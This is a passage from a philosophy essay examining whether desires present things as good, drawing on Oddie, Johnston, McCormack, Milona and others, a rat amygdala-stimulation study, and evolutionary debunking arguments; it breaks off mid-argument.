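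Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, describe an experiment that counts against the view that desire detects value. They used a virus to make cells in part of the rats' amygdala respond to laser light. An electrified rod stuck out into the cage, and the laser came on whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod. The main comparison was between 16 of these rats and 6 controls whose cells did not respond to the light.

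The controls touched the rod once or twice and then kept as far away as they could. Many pushed bedding over it, as rats do with threats. The stimulated rats touched it an average of five times on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third, and took a shock each time. About two thirds nibbled or chewed the rod. In a later test, all five stimulated rats climbed over a barrier to reach it. Others worked to hear a sound they had previously heard near the rod. When the researchers stopped using the laser, the rats almost entirely stopped chewing after the first shock, and seven of eight reduced their approaches and touches by more than half.

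The stimulated rats flinched at each shock, as the controls did, so the laser probably had not simply numbed them, although Warlow and colleagues allow that it may have dulled mouth pain in a few. They also distinguish "wanting what hurts" from wanting to be hurt. The rats sniffed the rod closely and sometimes held back a paw, rather than throwing themselves on it. But the shock contributed to the attraction, because the laser produced no such interest in a nearly identical rod without electricity.

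In another test, the researchers gave rats a choice between sugar and cocaine. By the fourth day, stimulated rats chose whichever one came with the laser 87% of the time, while controls chose the two about equally. So the researchers could control what a rat pursued without making it any better for the rat. But a surgeon can also make people see flashes of light by stimulating the visual part of the brain, and this does not show that eyesight fails to detect light. The experiment shows that attraction can go badly wrong under interference. It would count more heavily against desires as a guide to value if drugs or stress often had similar effects outside the laboratory. Warlow and colleagues suggest that something like this may happen in addiction and in some cases of self-harm.

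Neither experiment refutes the appearance thesis. The laser may have made the rod falsely seem good to the rats, much as the demon makes turning on radios seem good to Oddie's Radiowoman. Perhaps the rats had only a bare urge, but a defender who says so merely because nothing about the rod was good would be making her thesis true by definition. We can't tell from behaviour alone which description is right.

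The distinction between wanting and liking raises a different problem for Oddie. If pleasantness represents things as good, as the evaluativists discussed earlier believe, then things may appear good to an animal in "liking", while "wanting" may only move it to act. The depressed hiker who enjoys music but never wants to put it on would fit this picture. Oddie can answer that "liking", as Berridge measures it, is mostly a response to something already in the mouth, while a desire concerns something still to come. An addict's next dose may look wonderful to him even if he will hardly enjoy it. This answer is plausible, and it implies that something can seem good to the person who desires it without his expecting to enjoy it. But evidence for it could come only from people who can report how things seem to them.

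### Are desires beliefs about reasons?

Alex Gregory explains the connection between desire and the good without appealing to appearances. *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* (McCormack 2023) describes his view as follows. To want to do something is to believe that you have a reason to do it, provided that the belief also disposes you to act. A desire may come with a feeling but does not need one. This view easily explains why people's desires make sense of their actions. It also allows for the depressed hiker, who can believe that she has a reason to help without that belief disposing her to do so.

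Gregory's main evidence is that people can reason their way out of a desire but not out of the Müller-Lyer illusion. For example, someone who wants a coffee might stop wanting it when she remembers that it would be her third before noon and that a third makes her sick. Gregory concludes that desires respond to evidence because they are beliefs.

McCormack replies that this exaggerates how well desires respond. If you show someone that her belief is false, you expect her to give it up right away, but you don't expect her to stop wanting cake as soon as you convince her that it is bad for her. The difference is one of degree, since people also cling to beliefs, but it is systematic. If desires were beliefs, we would be constantly mistaken to treat them so differently. Gregory could say that beliefs about reasons are unusually prone to irrationality, especially when they motivate people. But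 McCormack points out that he would then need a separate explanation of how motivation comes under rational control, and explaining this was supposed to be an advantage of his view.

McCormack also has to explain why desires respond to evidence. Gregory anticipates the suggestion that beliefs change appearances, and answers that they don't do so in the way that evidence changes desires. Telling someone that there are snakes nearby may make vines look like snakes to her, but telling her that there are *no* snakes nearby might do the same by putting her on edge. People who give up a coffee for a reason, by contrast, are responding to the reason itself.

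McCormack answers that evidence affects a desire through its *base*, the perceptions, beliefs or imaginings to which the desire responds. He compares two women walking in a eucalyptus forest where the young trees have round leaves and the mature ones have long, trailing leaves. Valentina, who knows this, sees one kind of tree. Giulia sees two kinds until Valentina explains, and then the round-leaved trees look to her like young versions of the others. What she learned changed how the trees look to her in a way that makes sense. Similarly, someone who wants a coffee may remember that she has just brushed her teeth, imagine the taste of coffee mixed with mint, and no longer find the coffee attractive. Her desire changed because she pictured the coffee more accurately and her capacity to discriminate value responded to the new picture, not because she inferred anything from a belief about value.

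The desire can also persist after the correction. McCormack suggests that the capacity reacts too readily to some values, especially bodily pleasures, much as a baby's cry stands out from other sounds of the same loudness. Desires therefore respond to evidence less than beliefs do but more than aches, which stay the same whatever one learns about them. The account risks explaining too much, since McCormack can attribute a desire that changes to the capacity's success and one that persists to its failure. His claim that bodily desires are especially persistent makes the account easier to test.

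The salt experiment is awkward for both philosophers, but more so for Gregory. The rats' bodily state changed, but they received no new evidence about the lever, which still signalled the same intense saltiness. On Gregory's view, they must have formed a new belief about what they had reason to do without learning anything. McCormack can say that the capacity itself had changed, as hunger changes what tastes good, but he must then accept that evidence and imagination are not the only rational or useful influences on a desire.

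### Dogs and babies

A dog can want to play ball, and so can a child too young to think that playing ball is good. This is a familiar objection to the view that desires are beliefs about value, and it applies at least as strongly to the view that they are beliefs about reasons. Döring and Eker advise some caution, since what it takes to have a concept is disputed, and a strict enough standard might imply that dogs have no beliefs at all. Still, children acquire concepts of value well after they start wanting things.

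Döring and Eker acknowledge that the appearance thesis has an advantage here. A ball can look red to a child who has no concept of red, so perhaps playing with it can seem good to her before she has any concept of goodness. But we can check whether she sees red by testing whether she can tell apart red and green balls that are otherwise alike. It is harder to say what would show that playing seems *good* to her, and not just that she feels drawn to it. If a defender of the thesis has no evidence except that the child wants to play, they have assumed what they needed to show.

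### The restricted thesis

The cases are compatible with the narrower claim that when a person feels attracted to something, it seems good to her in at least one respect, whatever she believes about it. This claim covers wishes as well as desires she could act on, but not standing desires, compulsions or the behavioural wanting of Gosling's visitor. It also allows that something a person admires or enjoys may seem good to her without her wanting it.

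The claim is not trivial, because someone can grant that a thing attracts her and deny that it seems good. A pure Satan would be a counterexample if he existed. For ordinary people, the best evidence for the claim is that attraction usually depends on a feature they could mention in the thing's favour, and fades when they learn that the thing lacks it, as Pauline's would. The evidence is much weaker for animals and infants, who cannot tell us what they find attractive.

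Oddie has to give up the claim that desiring something is the same as experiencing it as good, and this affects his argument from the oddity of "it is good, but I have no desire for it". If people can also experience goodness in admiration or pleasure, someone may say this sincerely from her own experience, so her lack of desire does not show that she is relying on what others have told her. Oddie can still claim that felt desires are evidence of value. Johnston loses less because the acquaintance thesis covers only some felt desires, but he still has to explain how a rat's attraction to an electrified rod differs from awareness of something good.

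## Wanting what does not yet exist

When the hiker wants to relieve the man's pain, he is still in pain. The relief may come in an hour or not at all, so it is hard to see how she could be in direct contact with its goodness now. *Desire, Imagination, and the Guise of the Good* (2017) raises this as a problem for anyone who compares desire with perception, since perception at least purports to represent what is actually around us. As an argument against the acquaintance thesis, it goes as follows:

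1. People are acquainted only with what exists and is present to them.
2. People typically desire states that do not obtain.
3. If a state does not obtain, its value does not exist and is not present to anyone.
4. So a typical desire is not acquaintance with the value of what the person desires.

Oddie can accept every step as long as he claims only that desires are appearances, because something can seem good whether or not it exists. But in his chapter for Lauria and Deonna's collection he also holds that desires amount to perceptions of value when conditions are right, so he needs to answer the argument. He would most naturally reject step 3. He quotes with approval Dennis Stampe's formula that what someone wants seems to her as if it *would be* good if it came about. It is already true that relief would be good for the man, so there is a fact for the hiker to perceive while the man is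 still in pain. However, a fact about what would be good is not the goodness itself. A glass on a shelf would break if it fell, but there is no breakage to see, and people know that the glass is fragile mainly because they know what glass is like.

Milona proposes another present object for desire, a *reason* to act. In *Armchair Evaluative Knowledge and Sentimental Perceptualism* (Milona 2023), he describes a walker, Felicity, who comes across an injured hiker and wants to help. He thinks the injury appears to her as a reason to help. Both the injury and the reason exist before anyone acts. This is probably the best way to find a present object for desire, but it changes the claim, since Felicity is then aware of a reason to help rather than the value of the man's relief. It also works less well when the source of the reason is far away. For example, Juliet may long for Kyoto from an office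 in Europe, far from whatever makes Kyoto worth visiting.

Johnston accepts the part of step 1 that says the value must be real, but rejects the part that says it must be present. He thinks people can be aware of a value that is not present by imagining correctly, though he says little about how this works. In *Desire, Imagination, and the Perceptual Analogy*, Kael McCormack (writing as McCormack-Skewes, 2021) takes the same approach and tries to fill in the details, which are discussed below.

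### Why desires end when they succeed

A separate problem arises once the desired object exists. Suppose a rescue team carries the man down and a doctor stops his pain. The hiker no longer wants the pain to stop, because it has, but its stopping still seems just as good to her. If the desire has ended and the appearance of goodness has not, they can't be the same state. The idea that nobody can desire what she believes she already has goes back at least to Plato, and Federico Lauria calls it the "death of desire".

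Strictly, this counts only against the claim that people desire whatever seems good to them. Oddie doesn't need that claim, and the cases of admiration and enjoyment in the last section already made it doubtful. But Lauria points out that giving it up leaves something unexplained. If a thing's seeming good *was* the desire for it yesterday, why does it still seem good today, when the desire is gone?

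Oddie's main answer is that the desire survives. He thinks that to want something, in the broadest sense, is to prefer it to its absence, and that this preference can stay the same while a person's beliefs change. He imagines Héloïse, who would always rather that God existed but keeps changing her mind about whether God does.

| What Héloïse believes | How she feels | What kind of desire she has |
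|---|---|---|
| God may or may not exist | Hopeful | Prospective |
| God exists | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| God does not exist | Frustrated | Frustrated |

On this account, only *prospective* desire ends when a person gets what she wants. Oddie imagines Hillary Clinton winning the 2016 election. She stops wanting to *become* the first woman president, since that can happen only once, but she can still want to *be* president. If her preference had disappeared along with her uncertainty, she would be disappointed by her victory rather than satisfied with it.

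Oddie is right that something survives when a desire is satisfied, since being glad to have something differs from no longer caring about it. But what survives may be only a preference, and the acquaintance thesis concerns attraction. A person may prefer that a distant stranger's train arrive on time without feeling any attraction to the idea. Where attraction survives, it helps with the original objection. A listener taken with Yo-Yo Ma's playing wants to be hearing this music and is hearing it, so the object of her desire exists and is present. Satisfied desires may therefore be the best candidates for acquaintance with value, but they come too late to guide anyone towards what she lacks. The hiker, for example, needs to know whether helping is good before she helps.

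Lauria explains the end of desire differently. As Lauria and Deonna summarise his view, to desire a state is to represent it as what *ought to be*, and norms cease to exist once the world satisfies them. A desire rests on seeing something as good, and it moves people because they ought to bring about what ought to be. So the hiker can still see the man's relief as good after she stops representing it as something that ought to come about.

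Some norms lapse in this way. A woman who has repaid a loan no longer ought to repay it. But other norms stay in force while people comply with them. Nobody ought to torture the man beside the path, even though nobody is doing so. Olivier Massin, another contributor to the collection, similarly observes that a person can believe that things are exactly as they should be. Success ends the need to *do* something, so "to be pursued" explains the end of desire better than "ought to be".

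Oddie's magnetism argument relied on a broader formula of this kind, on which a desired thing presents itself as needing to be "pursued, or promoted, or preserved or embraced". People stop pursuing what they have obtained, but they can still preserve and embrace it. So "pursued" explains why the hiker's desire ends, and the rest of the phrase explains why Clinton's desire to be president would not. This is consistent if "desire" covers both states, as Oddie came to think, but then the formula doesn't explain why desires in general should end.

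Massin has a different argument for connecting desire with what ought to be. To forbid something is to require that it not happen, and he thinks that to be averse to something is likewise to desire that it not happen. Good and bad are not related this way, since wearing a hat may be elegant without it being bad to go bareheaded. So desire and aversion look more like requirement and prohibition than like good and bad. But "better" and "worse" also fit the pattern, because if wearing the hat is better than not wearing it, then not wearing it is worse. Since Oddie takes preferring something to be its appearing better, he can explain the pattern without mentioning what ought to be.

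Lauria's view would help with absent objects, because it can be true now that someone ought to treat the man. But the objection about dogs and babies is harder for him to answer than for Oddie, since it is easier to believe that a walk attracts a dog than that the dog represents the walk as what ought to be. Lauria also thinks the experience of goodness precedes and explains the desire. If he is right, people who are acquainted with value get that acquaintance from whatever leads them to desire things, not from the desire itself.

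### Imagining what would be good

McCormack begins with the idea that an experience is awareness of a thing when the nature of the experience depends on the nature of the thing. How a rose looks depends on how the rose is. But a future state can't act on anyone now, so a desire must depend on its value in some other way. His proposal adapts Susanna Schellenberg's theory of perception, and has the following steps:

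1. The person imagines what the state would be like. Her imagining is the base of her desire and represents only non-evaluative features, such as where people are and what they feel.
2. If the imagining is accurate and unified, it gives her a view of the features that settle the state's value.
3. She exercises a capacity to discriminate value, which picks out the state's value from these features.
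4. The result is a felt desire, and both what it represents and how it feels reflect that value.
5. The capacity succeeds only if the state would really be good. Had it not been, the capacity would have misfired and the desire would have been an illusion of value.
6. So a desire that is awareness depends on the value of something that does not yet exist.

Johnston treats imagination as a source of knowledge about value, whereas McCormack thinks it only puts a person in a position to know.

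Suppose the man is lying on cold ground in the wind, and the hiker thinks of helping him to sit up behind a large rock. She imagines him out of the wind, with her coat round his shoulders, and feels drawn to doing it. If moving him would have that result, her capacity has picked out something good and her desire is awareness of its value. When she imagines the same scene with the wind blowing round the rock, the attraction fades, as we should expect if her desire depends on the features that make the move worth making.

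Now suppose that he has also injured his spine, and that sitting up could paralyse him. She doesn't know this, so she leaves it out of what she imagines. She feels the same attraction, and she has responded sensibly to everything she imagined. But sitting him up would be terrible, so her desire can't be awareness of its value. McCormack's requirement that the imagining be accurate correctly rules out her desire because of a fault in its base, not in her sense of what matters. If somebody tells her about the spine, she will picture the scene again and probably stop wanting to sit him up, although she cares about the same things as before.

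She may still have been aware of *something* good, since warmth and shelter would be good for an injured man. But that value belonged to the state she imagined, not the one she was about to cause.

Nobody imagines every detail. The hiker can leave out the colour of the rock, which doesn't affect the value of sitting behind it, but she can't leave out the spine. To check that her view was complete enough, she would have to know which features affect value, and that is part of what we hoped she could learn from her desire. McCormack can answer, in line with what he says about the zoo visitor, that her view only has to *be* complete enough, and that she doesn't have to be able to check that it is.

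The more serious worry is about the dependence in steps 5 and 6. Xanthippe became a widow when Socrates died, wherever she was. Being a widow strictly depends on a death, but it is not awareness of the death. Similarly, if we call the hiker's desire "awareness" only when helping would be good, then whether it is awareness depends on value, but perhaps only because of how we have classified it. She would feel the same attraction whether or not helping would be good.

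McCormack wants a closer connection, in which the content and feel of the desire also depend on value. But the content and feel of the hiker's desire depend directly on what she imagines, which she puts together from the man she sees and her memories of cold and pain. The future state contributes nothing. So the account explains how a desire can be a good guide to something absent, and why it is a better guide when the person pictures that thing properly. It doesn't yet show that the hiker is in contact with the value of what she pictures.

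Russell's list of the objects of acquaintance suggests a compromise, because it includes general ideas such as whiteness. Someone choosing paint from a sample knows the shade directly while the wall is still bare. Perhaps the hiker, having been cold and then warm before, is likewise acquainted with a *kind* of goodness, and judges that sitting behind the rock would have it. Milona considers a similar suggestion about goodness as such, and replies that it would create a peculiar asymmetry, because nobody in this tradition thinks that goodness in general causes our response when something valuable is in front of us.

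The paint sample makes the asymmetry seem less strange, since people who have seen a shade on a real surface can later think about where else it would go. But the compromise gives up much of the acquaintance thesis, because the hiker would be acquainted with a kind of value and would only *judge*, perhaps wrongly, that the man's relief would have it.

### Learning about value from an armchair

The hiker has the man in front of her, but Milona is interested in cases where nothing of value is present. For example, students in an ethics class consider whether it would be right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one stranger instead of five. They seem able to learn something about value by doing this, and seeing a real trolley kill someone would not obviously put them in a better position to judge. With a question of fact, such as what would happen if someone pushed her laptop off the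 table, she can predict the answer, but pushing the laptop would settle it. Milona borrows Sarah McGrath's observation that we do real experiments to learn about the physical world but generally seem to need only thought experiments to learn about value.

This is awkward for philosophers who think that knowledge of value comes from feelings roughly as knowledge of the physical world comes from perception. A feeling that is right only by accident, as Radiowoman's could be, does not give knowledge. The usual explanation of why ordinary perception is not right merely by luck is that the thing we perceive causes the experience. But an imagined case contains no wrongness or goodness that could cause a feeling.

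Philosophers who think that we know about value by reason often answer that these truths are *necessary*, meaning true in every possible world. On one version of this answer, an experience of a necessary truth can't be right by accident. Milona argues that this answer doesn't work for feelings, because the truths people learn from them are often *contingent*, meaning that they could have been false. Jacqueline imagines an athlete called Sydney uncaringly stamping on her toe. The thought makes her angry, and she learns that he would wrong her by doing it. But he might not wrong her if a brain injury had confused him or a drug had given him an overwhelming urge to stamp on toes. Her anger doesn't reflect these remote possibilities, and that isn't a fault in it. Feelings respond to features that normally go with a value as well as to features that guarantee it.

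Desires work in much the same way. To adapt another of Milona's examples, Eduardo may imagine his daughter's football match, want to be there, and so learn that he ought to go if she is playing. This would be false if his son had just had a serious accident. Eduardo learns a truth about what would be good or right in circumstances like his own, and its exceptions don't make it less useful.

Milona's solution, which the next section examines, is that feelings evolved to respond to features that usually accompany value in our world, and that the same dispositions operate when we imagine those features. If it works, past causal contact with value makes up for the lack of contact now. That may be enough for knowledge, but it is less promising for acquaintance, because a person can inherit these dispositions from ancestors who were in contact with value without being in contact with it herself.

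Another question is what a feeling about an imagined case represents. Milona tentatively suggests that it involves "a subtle illusion". On this view, Jacqueline's anger represents something as *actually* wrong, but she can easily tell that she is only imagining it, so she takes her anger as a sign of what would be wrong. This is quite attractive as a theory of knowledge. But if desires work the same way, then even the best desire for a merely imagined state is strictly inaccurate, and nothing inaccurate can be awareness of value. Defenders of the acquaintance thesis therefore need the alternative, on which the feeling represents what *would be* valuable. Milona sees a difficulty with this alternative, since an imagining doesn't represent anything about what would be the case, and its defenders have to explain how adding a feeling changes this.

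Imagination seems to be worse than experience when people imagine their own future lives, and Milona does not claim that it is always as good. A woman who dreams all summer of moving to a remote cottage, and then spends February there, will trust what she feels in February. McCormack can explain this easily, since the woman now has a much more accurate view of life in the cottage. But if a more accurate view can change so much, people have reason to be cautious about desires for things they have never had.

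### What a desire adds to its base

The hiker's desire depends on something else in her mind, whether she is responding to what she sees or to what she imagines. McCormack used this dependence to explain why desires respond to evidence. It also raises a doubt about whether the desire gives her any support of its own or only passes on the support that the perception or imagining already had.

One state depends *causally* on another if it occurs because of the other, and *epistemically* if the other justifies it. If a woman opens the curtains and sees that it is raining, her seeing the rain depends causally on her opening the curtains, but she doesn't infer the rain from the curtains. If she believes that a train leaves at nine because she read it in a timetable, her belief depends on the timetable both causally and epistemically, and would be undermined if the timetable were out of date.

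The hiker's desire to relieve the man's pain seems to depend on its base in both ways. If she had merely assumed that anyone sitting beside a path must be hurt, her desire would be no better founded than her assumption. But the base represents a man in pain and includes nothing about what is good. Her perception supports the claim that he is in pain, while her desire, if it supports anything, supports the claim that *if* he is in pain, it would be good to help him. She needs both to conclude that it would be good to help. When she learns that he is an actor, she gives up the first claim but keeps the second, which is the kind of conditional truth that Milona thinks people can learn through armchair reflection.

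When the base is an imagining, there is good reason to think it works more like drawing the curtains, because people can imagine whatever they like, and so an imagining has no justification of its own to pass on. If a desire for an imagined state supports a judgement about value, the support has to come from the capacity McCormack describes. The hiker also needs ordinary evidence that things would turn out as she imagines, evidence she lacked in the case of the injured spine.

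A sceptic may deny that the desire adds even the conditional claim. If someone asks the hiker how she knows that helping would be good, she will mention the man's pain, not her desire. Perhaps, as Atiq thinks, our evidence about value consists entirely of natural facts, and her desire is only a response to that evidence. The walker who went past would then have had the same evidence. Oddie can reply that someone asked how she knows it is raining also points at the window and doesn't mention her visual experience.

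This is a fair reply, but the comparison is not exact. The woman could not have worked out that it was raining without seeing the rain or some sign of it, but the walker who felt nothing could still have used the principle that suffering is bad to work out that helping was good. Oddie would then ask how the walker knows the principle. If the walker learned it from other people, who learned it from others, somebody presumably had to discover it in another way.

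### Where reasons stop

A similar question arises about reasons for action. Asked why she is cutting a branch, the hiker answers that she needs it for a splint to keep the man's leg still, which will ease his pain. If someone asks why she should ease his pain, she may have no further purpose to mention. Such a chain of reasons might go on forever, return to where it started, or stop at something for which she has no reason, and none of these seems to justify cutting the branch.

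Perceptual accounts are meant to end this regress. Stampe argued that a desire, like a perception, has authority without support from the intellect. The chain can then stop at the hiker's desire that the man be out of pain. The desire gives her a reason because his being out of pain seems good to her, and an appearance of goodness, unlike a belief about goodness, needs no further reason.

A chain of practical reasons can end in a desire even though the desire depends epistemically on its base and so needs support from ordinary evidence. Somebody can still ask the hiker whether the man is really in pain, but this is a question about the facts, and she can answer it by looking. She doesn't have to give another reason to value his relief, so the regress doesn't start again.

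We ask people to explain their desires in a way that we don't ask them to explain why a rose looks red. It is reasonable to ask someone, "What do you see in him?" An answer that mentions his patience with his mother describes more fully what the desire is based on, and the justification may still end with that desire. If the answer is his money, it gives a further purpose, and the justification continues. A perceptual account therefore works only when a person desires something for its own sake.

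Döring and Eker raise a different difficulty in a note to their chapter in Lauria and Deonna's collection. They allow that an experience of something as good may justify the *judgement* that it is good, but deny that it can justify an action directly. If they are right, the hiker's desire justifies her judgement, and her judgement justifies what she does. The regress still ends, but one step further back. This is a bigger problem for Johnston, who wanted the hiker's desire to make sense of her helping before she had judged anything.

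Oddie himself says that desires generate reasons only on certain conditions. He accepts that if nothing is good, desires may give people only the illusion of having reasons. The hiker can end her list of reasons with a desire as long as there is value for the desire to present, but pointing to the desire will not persuade someone who doubts that anything has value.

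## How a desire could be about value at all

Suppose the hiker's desire to help the injured man does present helping as good. The man's grimace and the angle of his leg caused the desire, and it isn't obvious how a desire with those causes could be about goodness. Defenders of the appearance thesis have to explain this as much as Johnston does, because even a false appearance of goodness has to be about goodness.

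Mark Schroeder raised the problem against Sergio Tenenbaum. Tenenbaum (2009), in *The Basic Framework*, defends a version of the appearance thesis on which a desired thing appears good from a certain evaluative perspective. If the good is independent of desire, Schroeder asks, "how does [desire] get to be about it?" He compares desire with a greenish visual experience. Philosophers disagree about what makes this an experience of green, rather than of orange or squareness, but they mostly agree that something must connect the experience with green. Karl Schafer thinks this may be the most serious problem for anyone who says that desires have evaluative content. Milona, who quotes both, agrees that the comparison between feeling and perception fails without an answer.

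Only realists face this problem, since it does not arise for people who think that desire creates value.

### Felt character and tracking

Most theories of what makes a perception about one thing rather than another belong to one of two families. On *phenomenal* theories, an experience represents squareness because of what the experience is like, so even a brain in a vat with no connection to any apple could have an experience of an apple. On *tracking* theories, what an experience is about depends on its relations to things in the world, such as what causes it and what it varies with.

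A realist who accepts a phenomenal theory can say that the attraction the hiker feels is simply what it is like for helping to seem good. In support, Milona observes that many philosophers find it hard to describe feelings without evaluative words. For example, to someone indignant at the harsh punishment of a toddler, the punishment seems *unjust*. It is less clear that describing a desire requires such words. A woman who wants coffee can describe the taste she imagines, her restlessness, and how her thoughts keep returning to the kitchen without calling anything good. Her feeling might be closer to a command, "get that!", than to an appearance of value.

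The quick answer also gives us no reason to think that desires are ever accurate. If felt character alone made desires about goodness, they would be about goodness even in a world where nothing was good.

Milona says he increasingly favours phenomenal theories of content, but he bases his answer on tracking. When people see apples, some tracking relation normally connects their experiences with apples, whichever theory of content is correct. So if a similar relation connects desire with value, that is evidence that desires are about value, even for someone who rejects tracking theories.

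### What tracking requires

The simplest tracking relation is *covariation*. One thing carries information about another if the two tend to vary together, even weakly, as smoke does with fire. The hiker's desires to help carry information about injuries if she has those desires more often when people are hurt.

But her desires to help also vary with loose rock and the arrival of rescue helicopters, and they aren't about either. We could rule out the helicopters by requiring that a desire be caused by what it's about. An injury brings the helicopter and also makes her want to help, but the helicopter doesn't cause her desire. However, most experiences have a chain of causes. When someone sees a solid table, the light that reaches her retina both varies with her experience and causes it, yet she sees the table and not the pattern of light. The hiker's desire likewise has the man's expression,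 his broken leg and his fall among its causes, and we still need to know which, if any, the desire is about.

*Biological function* is meant to settle this. On the usual account, the functions of a part of the body are those of its effects that explain why natural selection favoured it. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, gives the example of the pancreas, which has the function of producing certain hormones because producing them helped animals to survive. Vision, similarly, has the function of detecting solid objects. It also responds to light, but only as a means of detecting objects. Combining the three requirements, Milona works with the view that a perception is about whatever it has the biological function of varying with and being an effect of. (A later section asks whether training could provide such functions instead of natural selection.)

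Function also explains how a state can be mistaken. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, and a desire could have the function of responding to value even when it responds to an actor's groans. Covariation alone cannot explain this. If the hiker's desires varied with good acting as well as with injuries, they would carry information about both, and we could not call either response an error.

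Philosophers dispute every part of this account. Karen Neander thinks that causation and function are enough without covariation, while Ruth Millikan and David Papineau deny that information belongs in the analysis. Milona chose a demanding version so that satisfying it would also satisfy some of the weaker ones. He therefore has to show that values cause desires and that desires have the function of responding to values.

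### Oddie's test for causes

Chappell quotes Oddie as saying that "Values can affect us, causally". Oddie tests for causes with an idea adapted from Stephen Yablo's work on how mental states cause actions. On this test, a cause must be sufficient for its effect in the circumstances, and the effect would not have happened without it.

In Milona's illustration, a father goes to buy a shirt for his son, whose favourite colour is purple and who dislikes green, yellow and blue. The father buys a magenta shirt but would have been just as happy with another of the shop's purple shirts. Milona then applies the test to his walker, Felicity, who wants to help a hiker with a severe gash from falling over a rocky embankment. A badly twisted ankle, dehydration or a snakebite would have produced the same desire, though the last two are not clearly injuries. A mild cut, or an arm already in a cast, probably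 would not have.

| Possible cause | Was it sufficient? | Did the effect require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The shirt is coloured | No, he would have left a green one | Yes |
| The shirt is magenta | Yes | No, another purple would have done |
| The shirt is purple | Yes | Yes |
| The man has a severe gash | Yes | No, a twisted ankle would have done |
| The man has an injury | No, a mild cut would not have moved her | No, dehydration would have done |
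| There is a reason to help the man | Yes | Yes |

Being magenta is a way of being purple, so if an object's being magenta causes something, its being purple can be a cause too. Chappell explains that Oddie uses this relation between a general property and its more specific forms to show how values could have effects without being natural properties. On this view, the man's gash is one specific way for there to be a reason to help him.

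Felicity would also have wanted to help if the man had been a prankster covered in mud and red paint. Milona points out that a hologram of a rock could likewise make someone seem to see a rock, and nobody concludes that rocks don't cause people to see them. The relevant comparison is with what would have happened if there had been no reason to help. If pranks are rare on that path, she would probably have met an ordinary walker eating his lunch and felt no desire to help him. Milona grants that some reasons are too slight to move her, but a square object can also be too small for anyone to see.

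### Does desire respond only to need?

A sceptic can agree that these cases have something in common but deny that it is a value. The gash, the ankle, the dehydration and the snakebite all leave the man in serious trouble that he can't easily deal with alone. The mild cut and the arm in a cast do not. So *need* passes Oddie's test just as well as *a reason to help*, because the two are present in the same cases and absent in the same cases.

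To tell whether Felicity's desire responds to the man's need or to a reason to give him water, we would need a case with one and not the other. Suppose he is badly dehydrated but is on a hunger and thirst strike, and asks her not to give him water. If her desire to give him some disappears, perhaps it was responding to a reason that his request removed. But the sceptic can say it was responding to his need and his wishes together, and both are natural facts. If the desire persists, Oddie can say there is still a reason to give him water, although his request outweighs it. Felicity's reaction will not settle the dispute unless we already agree about what reasons there are.

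The realist can make a better case by considering other desires, since people also want to hear a cello or see Kyoto, and these desires don't have need in common. Baysan (2026), in *Evaluative properties and their non-causal powers*, endorses T. M. Scanlon's observation that we call things good on such varied grounds that no single natural property seems to provide the reason in every case. If all felt desires respond to one thing, it probably isn't an ordinary natural property like need.

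But perhaps desires don't all respond to one thing. The desire to help might respond to need, and the desire to drink to a lack of water. The sceptic could also combine these into one long disjunction of need, or a lack of water, or a ravishing tone, or anything else that attracts people. Milona reports Oddie's reply that such a grotesque disjunction is not a real property and so can't cause anything.

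Oddie counts a property as real if it is *convex*, which means roughly that everything between two of its instances is also an instance. Every shade between two purples is purple, but some shades between purple and yellow are neither, so *purple or yellow* fails the test. Chappell objects that almost any concept will pass, because we can compare cases in so many ways that some pair of instances will have only other instances between them.

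A bigger problem is that convexity can't separate goodness from a complete list of the ways to be good. If the list is complete, a possible case is on it exactly when it is good. Whatever lies between two good cases is then good if and only if it is on the list, so either goodness and the list are both convex or neither is. Another answer from Milona is that the list might be just a clumsy way of picking out the reason itself. This is consistent, but a projectivist can say that the only thing connecting the items on the list is that people are attracted to them.

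Oddie's test shows how values, if they exist, could cause desires. This answers the objection that the idea makes no sense, but it doesn't show that values do cause desires.

### What desires are for

Milona also has to show that desires have the *function* of responding to value. He begins with the fairly common view in psychology that natural selection favoured certain basic feelings, including fear, lust, disgust, anger and parental concern. As Milona presents it, Simon Blackburn objects that selection is far more likely to have favoured feelings for the behaviour they caused than for detecting value. A mother who felt drawn to her crying baby would feed it and the baby would live, seemingly regardless of whether feeding it was good.

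Milona replies that one feeling can have both functions, drawing on Artiga's point about cockroaches. A cockroach has two short appendages at its rear, covered in fine hairs that sense moving air. When an approaching predator disturbs the air, neurons connected to the hairs fire, and the cockroach runs the other way. The neurons would have been useless unless they both detected where predators were and made the cockroach run. A desire could similarly have the functions of responding to a value and making someone act.

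Artiga describes Fred Dretske's variation, in which detection doesn't explain why selection favoured the mechanism. A neural state happens to occur when predators are near and to make the animal flee. Selection preserves this arrangement because fleeing is useful, and the state acquires the function of indicating predators only after that. So even if Blackburn is right about why selection favoured a feeling, it doesn't follow that the feeling detects nothing.

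This is a good answer to Blackburn as far as it goes, but the cockroach example assumes that the thing detected has effects. Predators eat cockroaches that fail to notice them. In the case of parental concern, we can explain why selection favoured it without mentioning the goodness of feeding babies, because a baby starves if its mother fails to respond to it. Milona claims only that *if* values have effects, being able to detect them would often have helped our ancestors to reproduce.

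He uses everyday explanations to support the idea that values have effects. People say that an unreasonable verdict led to a riot, or that bad parenting caused someone's depression. The verdict is a weak example, because people might still have rioted if they had wrongly believed it was unreasonable. Bad parenting is a stronger one, because neglect can harm a child even when nobody thinks it is bad. But the neglect alone may cause all the harm, in which case calling it "bad" adds only our opinion to the explanation.

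Realists who think that values have no effects cannot use this answer. According to Baysan, being good gives a thing a *non-causal* power. A café's being good gives someone a reason to go there, but not by causing anything. Such a power may explain how goodness gives people reasons, but it could not have affected which of our ancestors survived.

Even if values have effects, a tracking theory may not make desires about *goodness*. On such a theory, fear seems to be about danger, hunger about food, and parental concern about a child's distress, because these were useful to detect. If all such feelings have the function of responding to a single thing, it seems more likely to be whatever helps an animal leave descendants than whatever is good, yet nobody thinks the hiker's desire is about descendants.

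Milona could say that the value of helping someone in need is nothing more than a certain kind of need. The hiker's desire would then be about value because it is about need. But nothing about the desire shows that the value and the need are identical, which is the same problem that came up earlier with pain and its badness.

### The debunking argument

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, develops thoughts like Blackburn's into an argument against value realism. Applied to desires, it goes roughly as follows:

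1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people desire.
2. It favoured desires that led our ancestors to leave more descendants.
3. It would have favoured the same desires whatever was good.
4. So if value is independent of our attitudes, it would be luck if our desires matched it.
5. Luck on this scale is very unlikely.
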